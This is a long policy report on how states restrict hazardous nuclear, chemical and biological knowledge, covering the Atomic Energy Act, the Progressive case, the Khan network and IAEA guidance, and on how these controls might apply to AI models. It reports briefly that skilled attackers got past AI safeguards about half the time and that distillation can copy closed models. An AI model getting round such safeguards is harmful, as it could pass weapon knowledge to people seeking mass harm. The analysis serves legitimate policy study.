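# Controlling hazardous scientific information: international regimes for chemical, nuclear and biological knowledge

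## Dangerous knowledge and the ways states restrict it

Hazardous information is true technical information whose spread could help someone cause mass harm, such as the design of a nuclear warhead or the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. States have tried to limit its spread since the 1940s. The United States began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a secrecy law that denied information even to the British scientists who had worked on the first atomic bomb. Controls on chemical and biological knowledge came later and are mostly looser. Today's controls include secrecy laws, export licences, arms control treaties and much voluntary guidance. Most date from a time when technical knowledge was held either in documents or in people's heads. An AI model that answers technical questions for anyone who asks fits neither category, and officials who run the older controls have started to discuss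 how to respond.

Almost all hazardous scientific knowledge also has peaceful uses. Enrichment technology makes reactor fuel as well as bomb material, and vaccine developers need the same viral sequences that an attacker would. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use, and its peaceful uses are the main reason states tend to restrict it only in part instead of banning it outright.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term excludes falsehoods, though they also do plenty of damage. A "data hazard" comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An "idea hazard" can come from a general idea alone. Once the world knew that a fission bomb worked, for example, any capable physicist knew that building one was worth the effort. An "attention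 hazard" comes from pointing out which methods are potent. Most of the huge number of possible ways to do harm are useless, so this shortens an attacker's search even if every detail is already in a library. Clumsy censorship can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices the effort to hide something learns that it is worth finding.

So "it is already public" is a weaker defence than it sounds, though export law relies on it heavily, as described below. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) points out that a researcher who withholds a finding can still publish it later, but nobody can take back a disclosure. It also notes that secrecy slows science and prevents outsiders from catching errors or repeating the work. Bostrom catalogues the harms that knowledge can cause without weighing them against the benefits of openness.

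### What a weapon-maker needs

Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and skill as well as instructions. In a 1995 study of nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguished instructions from skill as explicit and tacit knowledge, and *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so stored, copied and sent. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be. People learn it through practice or from someone who already has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff.

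The historian Michael Aaron Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a weapons programme, but will make it costlier and slower and cause more early failures. The clearest case is the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed badly. They were also trying out novel designs, so inexperience was only part of the trouble. Even with stolen plans, Soviet scientists needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original American project, though much of that time went into building a nuclear industry. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb blueprint from China in 1982, with little effect on its pace.

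Some of the delays are short, however. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had the information and parts for their centrifuges but whose machines kept failing for reasons they could not explain. They lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before finding the cause, a small detail of how technicians handled the parts.

The barrier also weakens over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later automated the work, and laboratories now buy a machine and train people to run it. Most of the evidence on this barrier comes from state nuclear programmes with large budgets, and it may be a poor guide to what a small group could do in biology, where the equipment is cheaper.

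Materials and equipment, skill, and explicit instructions each call for a different kind of control. Customs officers can weigh and count materials and equipment. Skill travels with people, so a state that wants to contain it has to monitor who trains where. Explicit instructions are the hardest of the three to restrict because they are the easiest to copy.

### Four instruments

States and institutions use four instruments to restrict hazardous information, and the same four turn up in nuclear, chemical and biological policy.

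Classification is the strictest way states restrict dangerous knowledge. An official marks a piece of information as secret, and from then on only people with clearance may hold it or pass it on. Classification binds mainly officials and contractors, though some laws apply to anyone who passes on a secret. Leakers can lose their careers and go to prison. However, a government cannot classify what a foreign laboratory has discovered independently.

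Under export licensing, a national agency decides which goods and know-how need a licence to leave the country, and its rules bind the companies, universities and individuals who send them. Violators face fines, prison or a ban on exporting. According to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the US rules, an engineer who briefs a foreign national inside the United States on controlled technology has exported it, which lawyers call a deemed export. Sending non-public data abroad electronically also counts as an export. The public-domain exemption is the large exception. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* explains that the rules do not cover unclassified technology that anyone can find in a library or hear about at an open conference.

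With restricted access, whoever holds the information, perhaps a laboratory, a database manager or a company, vets people and decides whom to let in. Only those people are bound, usually by contract, and they usually just lose access if they breach the terms, unless a statute adds a penalty. Wasil and colleagues stress that developers have many options, including sharing with the public, with screened applicants or with a few trusted researchers, and releasing in stages. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted public access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that companies usually see such risks long before governments can respond. But Anthropic's decision bound nobody else.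 In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) call this a collective action problem and conclude that self-governance by the industry will not be enough.

The rest is non-binding guidance published by international organisations and professional bodies. Those who ignore it risk at most some harm to their reputation, or losing a grant if a funder has made the advice a condition. Its one real advantage is that states will often accept as advice what they would refuse as law.

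### Treaties and bodies

International rules sit on top of these national tools. Most of them govern goods and conduct, and few mention information at all.

| Treaty or body | Is it binding? | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Yes, on its parties | Goods and conduct: handing over nuclear weapons or helping others to make them |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Its inspection agreements bind the states that conclude them; its security guidance does not bind | Inspections cover nuclear material and sites; the guidance also covers information |
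| Supplier groups: informal clubs of exporting states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group | No; members apply the shared lists through national law | Goods and related technology |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the organisation that carries it out, the OPCW | Yes, on its parties | Chemicals, plants and conduct, with no rule on publication |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Yes, on its parties, but it has no inspectors | Agents, equipment and conduct, with no rule on publication |
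| World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on high-risk research | No | Research conduct and information |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Yes, on all UN members | Goods, conduct and listed technology |

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* binds every UN member, whatever treaties it has signed, because the Council adopted it in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on all states. The resolution requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw their attempts, and to control "related materials", with penalties for breaking export rules. These duties extend to knowledge only through a footnote, which defines related materials to include technology that could be used to design or produce such weapons, provided that a multilateral agreement or national control list covers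 it.

Twelve years later the Council came closer to naming information directly. The text of Resolution 2325, as printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016)*, covers intangible technology transfer, meaning controlled know-how that moves by e-mail, speech or teaching with no goods shipped. It also covers information usable for such weapons. In the 2004 text the Council "decides" that states shall act, but in this paragraph it only "encourages" them to, "as appropriate". The debate that day helps explain why stronger wording was out of reach. China's representative warned against measures that would impinge on sovereignty, and New Zealand's foreign minister complained that the Council could not even agree to offer states help before they asked for it.

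Enforcement is also weak. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether its monitoring committee and supporting states could secure implementation worldwide. In 2016 a speaker at the Council said that the committee's nine experts could not keep pace with 193 countries. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), reports that in March 2026 the committee had no appointed chair, its expert group had vacancies, and six of ASEAN's eleven members had passed export control laws. The committee had just published its first technical guide on export controls, which is voluntary. A full review is due in 2027. Participants at a June 2026 symposium on the resolution discussed AI and intangible transfers, but no state has taken on a duty as a result.

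States that gave up these weapons wanted scientific exchange in return, so the treaties also commit their parties to share knowledge for peaceful purposes, under Article IV of the NPT, Article XI of the CWC and Article X of the BWC. The preamble to Resolution 1540 repeats the idea and adds that states must not use peaceful aims as a cover for proliferation.

Carrigan found that successful nuclear weapons programmes almost never recruited foreign experts, but sent their own people abroad to train, often in the name of civilian energy, and brought them home. Five laboratory heads in South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The exchange that the NPT promises is therefore also one of the main routes by which tacit knowledge spreads. After repeated nuclear tests by North Korea, the Security Council closed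 this route for that one country with a binding ban on specialised teaching and training that could contribute to its weapons programmes (UN Security Council, 2016).

### How an AI model answers, and where it can be restricted

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set them. Developers collect and clean vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. In post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise those they do not. When a user asks a question, the model computes a reply piece by piece from the question and the weights. It does not look up a stored page unless the developer has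 connected it to a search tool, and it contains no file on a given subject that an engineer could delete.

A developer, or a government acting through one, can restrict such a model at four points.

The earliest is the training data. Developers can remove dangerous material before training begins, though this does nothing for a model that already exists.

A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run and alter it without supervision. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

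If a model's weights stay private, its developer can decide who may use it and for what, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The final point of control is the model's output, which may be text, code or designs. Post-training can teach a model to decline certain questions, and separate filters can block a question or an answer. The November 2025 update reports that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, so developers now layer measures at several stages.

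Even if a company keeps a model's weights secret, others can copy part of what they contain by using the answers the company sells. In a technique called distillation, developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one, and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

Three of these points have rough counterparts in the older instruments. A government can require a licence to export model weights, a company can vet users much as a laboratory vets visitors, and a data manager can leave dangerous records out of a training set. Outputs are harder to fit under those instruments because a model's answer is not quite a document.

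An official can classify a document, or an editor can hold it back, because it exists before anyone asks for it and has an author and a keeper. But an AI model may combine facts from dozens of papers, each harmless, into something that none of them contains. People did this long before AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts how Don Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, in 1986 through separate papers on blood viscosity, although no publication had linked the two. The finding was, in a sense, already in print, but nobody could read everything. The US government ran a similar exercise with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory gave three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of the subject, only unclassified sources to see whether they could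 produce a credible design, and they did.

That took physicists with doctorates. A model could do some of the same work for people without them, though Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports substantial uncertainty about how far this raises the real-world risk. The legal difficulty exists either way. The public-domain exemption would cover each of the scattered facts. US officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new, but they need an existing compilation to review. A model makes a new one for each user, often on a private company's servers, where the company's own filter is the first and perhaps only check.

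## Secrecy of nuclear weapon design under the US Atomic Energy Act

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus, and within months physicists in several countries understood that a uranium bomb might be possible. Some who had fled Europe for the United States feared that Germany would build one first. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia, tried from February 1939 to persuade colleagues to hold back their fission papers. Most of the Americans and British were willing, and the main journals agreed to cooperate. But Szilard's circle could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot's group in France, and the plan failed that year.

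The US government showed little interest. In April 1940 an admiral observing a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, and they did. By June the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that read fission papers before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Journals would print the withheld papers later under their original dates, so that researchers would not lose credit for discoveries they kept secret.

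One of the withheld papers, which reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, probably mattered a great deal. German scientists made an error in their own measurements of graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. But the censorship was incomplete. Berkeley scientists published a paper that contained a clue to plutonium, and the British protested through their embassy. A Soviet physicist also inferred that work on the atomic nucleus had become secret because American journals had almost stopped printing it. This is a fair example of what Bostrom, seventy years later, called an attention hazard.

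During the war the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb, enforced compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what their own jobs required. Civilian science administrators had adopted the rule in 1940, partly to convince the military that academics could keep a secret. The rule slowed the work, and Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that without it the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test this claim, and Szilard intensely disliked the Army's rules, but he also described scientists who deliberately broke them because following them would have delayed the project.

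### How Restricted Data works

Congress turned wartime secrecy into peacetime law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators could not draw a line between the two. One witness told them that basic knowledge and practical know-how run into one another "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet espionage broke during the debate, and the final Act restricted nearly everything. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force, replaced it and kept much the same rules on secrecy. Quist, writing in the early 2000s, counted these two Acts as the only US statutes that had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Other classified information is secret under presidential orders.

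Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon design information belongs to a legal category called Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for what officials have declassified. Anything that fits this definition is secret from the moment someone produces it, whereas an ordinary secret is classified only after an official decides that it needs protection. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born classified" or "born secret".

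In practice, officials still have to decide what fits the definition of Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that matches the definition counts as Restricted Data until the Energy Department's Director of Classification has ruled on it. The director starts from presumptions, such as that detailed weapon designs are secret and that basic physics, chemistry and biology are open. The director then considers how far publication would help another country or a terrorist group, what the public would gain from it, and whether the information is already so well known that classifying it would damage the credibility of the whole system. If significant doubt remains, the director has to leave the information unclassified. Quist doubts that the Act gives officials this much discretion, since the statute itself classifies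 the information.

The department writes the rulings into classification guides, which trained reviewers at laboratories and agencies use to mark documents. Reviewers can also classify two or more harmless facts that together amount to a classified statement ("association"), or a large collection whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds something ("compilation").

Officials declassify information topic by topic. The department reviews every classification guide at least every five years, and any member of the public may propose a topic for release. Since 1954 the test has been whether officials can publish the information "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The stricter 1946 test ruled out release if publication would harm national security at all. Congress relaxed it because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to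 share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries.

Leaked information stays classified, though officials will consider declassifying the topic if the leak is authoritative enough. People with clearances must not comment on the accuracy or classification status of anything they read in the open literature, because confirming a leak could do more damage than the leak did.

Between 1955 and 1978 officials declassified a great deal of information and came to regret releasing some of it. According to Quist, some of the material helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than expected, and India's 1974 nuclear test added to the worry. By the usual reading of the Act, officials could not reclassify what they had released. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy a weaker power to control certain unclassified nuclear information, but the department's own rules exempt documents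 that are already widely distributed, for instance to public libraries.

The penalty for passing on Restricted Data depends on intent. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who does so to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. A person who lacks that intent but has "reason to believe" that the data will have that effect faces up to ten years. These penalties apply whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully. Under the neighbouring section, acquiring Restricted Data is an offence only if the person intends harm or foreign advantage, so acquiring it out of curiosity alone is not a crime under that section.

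In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the regulations to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the Secretary of Energy extends them, though the department would withdraw the change if the public raised serious objections. Expiry would remove the procedures and criteria, but Restricted Data would remain because it comes from the statute.

### Private research and the SILEX process

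The definition of Restricted Data is not limited to government work, so a physicist who has never held a clearance or seen a secret document can produce it working alone. The Act forbids passing the idea on to people who lack authorisation, but not having it. Quist notes the odd possibility that someone could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

Officials have also softened this. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department then publishes a notice, which need not reveal any details.

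The Secretary first used this procedure in June 2001, for a process called SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). An Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed it as a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power stations. Any efficient enrichment method could also make bomb material, and a compact one might be harder for inspectors to find. The US and Australian governments had already signed an agreement to cooperate on the technology, so the American decision rested on that agreement as well as on American law.

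Secrecy News, a Federation of American Scientists publication, first called SILEX the only case of its kind but later corrected itself. The department's classification director remembered at least one other, involving a similar laser enrichment technology. A former director recalled that in the early 1970s the government had treated as classified some of the laser fusion work at KMS Fusion, a private company.

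Officials have mostly relied on voluntary requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their research on enrichment centrifuges, and they did. For other enrichment methods, it let private researchers work openly until a method looked capable of producing useful quantities. A 1972 notice told them to report at that point, which is when, according to Quist, the information became classified. This approach worked because the commission was dealing with a few organisations that it could contact directly and that had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with it.

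### United States v. Progressive

On 27 February 1979 the managing editor of The Progressive, a political monthly, sent the Energy Department a manuscript explaining how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had written it from publicly available material, interviews with scientists and department employees, and his own deductions. "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" argued that citizens could not judge nuclear policy while the government hid behind technical secrecy.

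The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and on 8 March the government sued for an injunction. Such an injunction is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. American courts are extremely reluctant to grant one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam.

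The magazine's main defence was that Morland had used nothing secret. It argued that any diligent person could find the same material and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government replied that some of the content had never appeared in print. It also argued more broadly that, even if the separate facts were public, the article was dangerous because it presented concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another". Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, supported the government with an affidavit stating that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the manuscript.

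On 26 March Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public, and that it had taken skill to recognise the relevant public facts and fit them together. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that the time saved could matter a great deal. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also requires a large industry and many talented scientists.

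Warren reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were historical, whereas this article was technical and Congress had passed a specific statute against disclosure. He based the decision on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. The argument is uncomfortable because it depends almost entirely on the worst case. A judge who accepts it could justify suppressing almost any information connected, however remotely, with a catastrophe. Warren seems to have been uneasy too. He offered the parties mediation before a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, an idea he took from the Federation of American Scientists, which had warned that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same conflict. The offer failed and the injunction took effect.

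The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months. While the appeal was pending, a researcher found a mistakenly declassified weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear documents as a hobby, wrote his own account of the hydrogen bomb design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in September. The government then dropped the case because the information was public. The ruling in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, consists of the word "dismissed". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the magazine published the article that November.

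No higher court therefore decided whether the government may apply the Atomic Energy Act to someone who works from public sources, or whether the compilation argument is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. Warren's opinion does not bind other judges, and he issued only a preliminary injunction, based on affidavits and without a trial. Quist knew of no other case in which the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. The lawsuit also did some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Readers had no way to tell whether Morland's guesses were right until the government, by suing, all but confirmed that he had found something important.

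### What design secrecy bought

The government had already tested how effective this secrecy was. The Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore exercise described in the previous section, began in 1964, the year China became the fifth country to explode a nuclear weapon. The "Nth country" was whichever one might come next. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined later, and Pipkorn left before the end.

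When the physicists wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons specialists at the laboratory worked out what the result would have been and sent it back. The physicists rejected the simpler of the two known types of bomb as too easy to prove anything. By 1967 they had a complete design on paper. The laboratory later told them that it would probably have worked, with a yield comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

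The Nth Country Experiment is strong evidence that secrecy could no longer keep a basic fission design from a state with competent physicists. It is much weaker evidence about anyone else, because Dobson and Selden were highly trained and had years to work on the problem. Their simulated experiments also had none of the accidents and ambiguous readings of real ones, and they did not have to obtain plutonium or machine any parts. The experiment took place after a decade of declassification, so it cannot show what secrecy had achieved in the 1940s, when less of the relevant information had been published.

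General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress in 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium was the hardest part of making a bomb. Knowledge of how to produce the material was therefore at least as important as a bomb design, and the most damaging known leak of it happened outside the United States. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which European companies supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to build its enrichment programme.

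From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of businessmen in several countries sold centrifuge designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received plans for a bomb, apparently Chinese in origin. In October 2003, Western governments had a ship stopped while it was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

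Secrecy failed in one sense, since Khan, an employee of one subcontractor, undid the precautions of three governments, and the American statute had no bearing on him. Yet his customers did not get far with information alone. In Carrigan's account, the Iranian engineers whose centrifuges kept failing had both this kind of information and the parts. Libya had a bomb design and a great deal of purchased equipment but never got an enrichment plant running. The seizure that ended the network was of hardware, which someone had to manufacture, ship and land at a port. Secrecy seems to have delayed proliferation, though probably not by much for a capable state, and control of materials and equipment seems to have been more effective. The two also supported each other, because a buyer who has to learn by trial and error needs more parts and more time, and so has more chances to get caught.

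### Non-assistance under Article I of the NPT

Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest international law comes to a general duty to keep bomb designs from spreading. In it, the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone. They also promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make or acquire them, which plainly rules out passing on a weapon design. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek or receive help in making them.

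The treaty does not define assistance or set any rule about secrecy. It leaves each government to decide what to classify, whom to give security clearance and how to punish leaks, with only advisory guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A nuclear power could in principle meet its treaty obligation with a much looser law than the American one.

The Khan affair exposed gaps in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has never joined the treaty, so its government had no duty under it, whatever it knew of the sales. China joined only in 1992, a decade after it reportedly gave Pakistan a blueprint. Several of Khan's associates worked from countries without nuclear weapons, and Article I does not restrict what such countries supply. Private persons are not parties to treaties, which is one reason the Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in the year Khan confessed. The same difficulty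 would arise if a company's AI model gave weapon advice to a user abroad. Article I is a promise by the US government about its own conduct, and it is unclear from the text whether tolerating a careless company would count as assistance.

### Restricted Data and the answers of AI models

The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, applies directly to private persons, and in *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue that it may already apply to AI. They rely on the two features of the law that caused trouble in 1979. First, Restricted Data is secret regardless of who produces it or how, even if a machine assembled the text. Second, if Warren was right, a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data even though the separate facts are not restricted. A model that gives a user working instructions for a nuclear bomb may therefore be communicating Restricted Data,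 even if every document in its training set was publicly available. Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that a court would find liability.

A prosecutor would still have to prove intent, or at least reason to believe, that the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson point out that once Warren had found the article dangerous, he more or less assumed that the publisher had reason to know it was. AI companies might have a weaker defense than the magazine had, because several have publicly warned that their models could soon help people build such weapons. If courts accepted these warnings as evidence against the companies that gave them, companies would have a reason to be less open about the danger.

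The argument has different consequences for closed and open-weight models. A company can filter a closed model's answers, so perhaps only a particular answer would be Restricted Data, not the model itself. Open-weight models lack this safeguard. If users can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model's weights, Zhang and Henderson suggest, the weights, or the part of them that encodes the secrets, may be secret from the moment of training. Publishing them would then be an unlawful disclosure that nobody could reverse. As the previous section explained, though, a model doesn't store each subject in a separate file, so officials would probably have to restrict the whole model or none of it.

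The two authors also conclude that the Act may override state laws on nuclear information, because it already covers that subject. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create. The governor vetoed it in 2024. They want the federal government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Act, and a procedure that smaller developers can use too, since the largest companies can already talk to officials informally.

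The free-speech objection starts from the weakness of the precedent. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects text generated by a language model because the model is a tool for speech, not because it has rights of its own. They think model weights are probably unprotected, but they would still treat a government restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint, and the classification of AI research as a classic example of one. They conclude that regulation would have to be carefully designed to survive in court.

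An injunction against a model would also be harder to write than the one in 1979. Warren had a manuscript in front of him, and the government could point to the passages it wanted removed. With a model, a court would have to forbid answers that nobody has seen yet, and it could hardly describe them precisely without disclosing the secret. A vaguer order would leave the company unsure what was forbidden, and a cautious company would probably block many legitimate answers about physics.

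The practical objections are at least as serious. A developer has to know what is secret to obey the law, but only people with a need to know can see the classification guides, and cleared experts are not allowed to confirm whether information from an open source is accurate. A company therefore cannot easily test its model for Restricted Data without government help. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a filter for nuclear conversations that the company built with the US nuclear security agency.

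It is also unclear who would do the classifying. If an answer counts as new, privately generated information, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has to classify it personally and in writing, which would be unworkable for a service that produces millions of answers a day. The government could avoid that step by arguing that the model had only rediscovered something already secret. Secrecy News draws this distinction between SILEX, a new invention, and Morland's article, which concerned a design the government had classified long before. On that reading, most dangerous answers about existing weapons would be Restricted Data at once, while a new design, arguably the more worrying case, would not be until one of those two officials classified it. These rules would not bind a foreign developer who posts model weights from abroad.

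Zhang and Henderson end by doubting the whole approach. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976 and whose work, by their account, the government classified. They expected the Act to become relevant as AI models approached the level of such a student, and the best models have since gone well past that level. If an ordinary person with a chatbot can repeat what Phillips did, they write, governments should perhaps put less effort into restricting information and more into stopping people from acting on it. For nuclear weapons, at least, there is an obvious way to do that, which is to control plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

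## The IAEA's guidance on sensitive nuclear information

Controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium also takes some secrecy, because a thief has to find out where the material is and how it is guarded. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), number 23-G in its Nuclear Security Series, advises governments on which facts of this kind to keep secret. It is the clearest case of an international body advising states on how to restrict information. The agency has been revising it since 2022, and the latest draft, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), keeps the same basic steps.

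### From national law to a single shipment

The IAEA calls information sensitive if its disclosure, alteration or loss could compromise nuclear security. For example, the security plan for a shipment of highly enriched uranium is sensitive because it gives the route, the times and the protection along the way.

The first step is to decide who is responsible for the rules. Most governments already have general secrecy rules, but rarely wrote them with nuclear sites in mind. The IAEA therefore advises each state to have a competent authority, often the nuclear regulator, issue specific rules, and to pass laws that punish anyone who breaks them. If each organisation made its own rules, a plant sending uranium might lock the transport plan in a safe while the haulage company e-mailed it to its drivers.

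The authority then identifies what is sensitive. The 2015 list includes guard forces, quantities of material, transport, computer systems, threat assessments and staff records, so it covers the shipment plan. But the general design of transport packages is usually public, and safety rules may require a label showing the contents for emergency crews. Operators can also misjudge what is sensitive, since details of a control system that seem routine to them may show an attacker where it is weak.

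The IAEA bases classification on the harm that disclosure would do. In its example scheme, information is "secret" if it could help someone cause grave damage at a nuclear site or during transport, "confidential" if the damage would be serious, and "restricted" if it would be significant. Civil nuclear organisations almost never use "top secret". A plan for moving weapon-usable uranium would probably be secret, while one for moving a weak medical source might only be restricted. This is more flexible than the American rule for Restricted Data, which is secret because of its subject. But the IAEA does not define grave, serious or significant damage, so two careful officials could easily classify the same plan differently. Overclassifying a plan costs money and makes staff take labels less seriously, but underclassifying it leaves it exposed. A large collection of plans may need a higher label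 than any one of them.

The label determines who may see the plan and how they must handle it. Only people who need the plan for their work get access, after background checks that are stricter at higher levels, and they lose access when they no longer need it. The dispatcher and the head of the escort would need the whole plan, but a police force along the way might need only the part covering its own stretch of road. Contractors have to agree in their contracts to follow similar rules and let inspectors in. Organisations should report serious breaches to the authority, even if doing so is embarrassing.

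The last step is to decide what to share or publish. If the uranium crosses a border, the IAEA advises the two governments to agree beforehand on how the receiving state will protect the plan, and to check whether that state's freedom-of-information law could require the plan's release. In some countries a secrecy label alone does not exempt a document from such a law. One office should handle all requests for sensitive information, because people sometimes ask several departments the same question in the hope that one will answer. Once the shipment has arrived, officials can lower the plan's classification, unless they expect to use the route again. They can rarely raise it later, because too many people may have copies.

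### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers civil material and facilities and focuses mainly on theft and sabotage. It leaves weapon design almost entirely to national secrecy laws. The 2015 edition came closest to covering it in an annex, which told officials to consider whether a disclosure would reveal design information useful for building a nuclear device. The edition's main list also included "details of sensitive technology", a phrase broad enough to cover centrifuge designs.

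The 2025 draft has neither. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, asked the agency to remove the annex examples because they related to nuclear weapons, and the agency agreed, according to the table of comments in the IAEA's *NST070, Information Security for Nuclear Security* (2025). The draft still treats parts of new reactor designs as sensitive, but only because an attacker might find weaknesses in them. Export lists are the main control on know-how that would help a government build a weapon.

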